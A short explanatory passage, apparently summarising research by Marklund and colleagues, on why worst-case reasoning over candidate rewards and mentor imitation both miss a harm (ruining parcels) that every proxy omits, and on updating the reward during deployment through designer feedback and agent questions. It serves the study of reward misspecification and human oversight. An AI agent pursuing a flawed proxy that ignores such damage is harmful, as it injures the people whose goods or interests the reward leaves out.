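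Taking the worst case over candidate rewards fails when they all omit the same harm. If none of them penalizes ruining parcels, route A still looks safe even though it ruins them. A mentor doesn't help either if the mentor has always taken A, because ruined parcels are then nothing new. Someone has to notice the damage and change the reward. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy while the agent is working, so that the designer can give feedback on its behavior and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem doesn't cover agents that learn this way, and they leave open when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.
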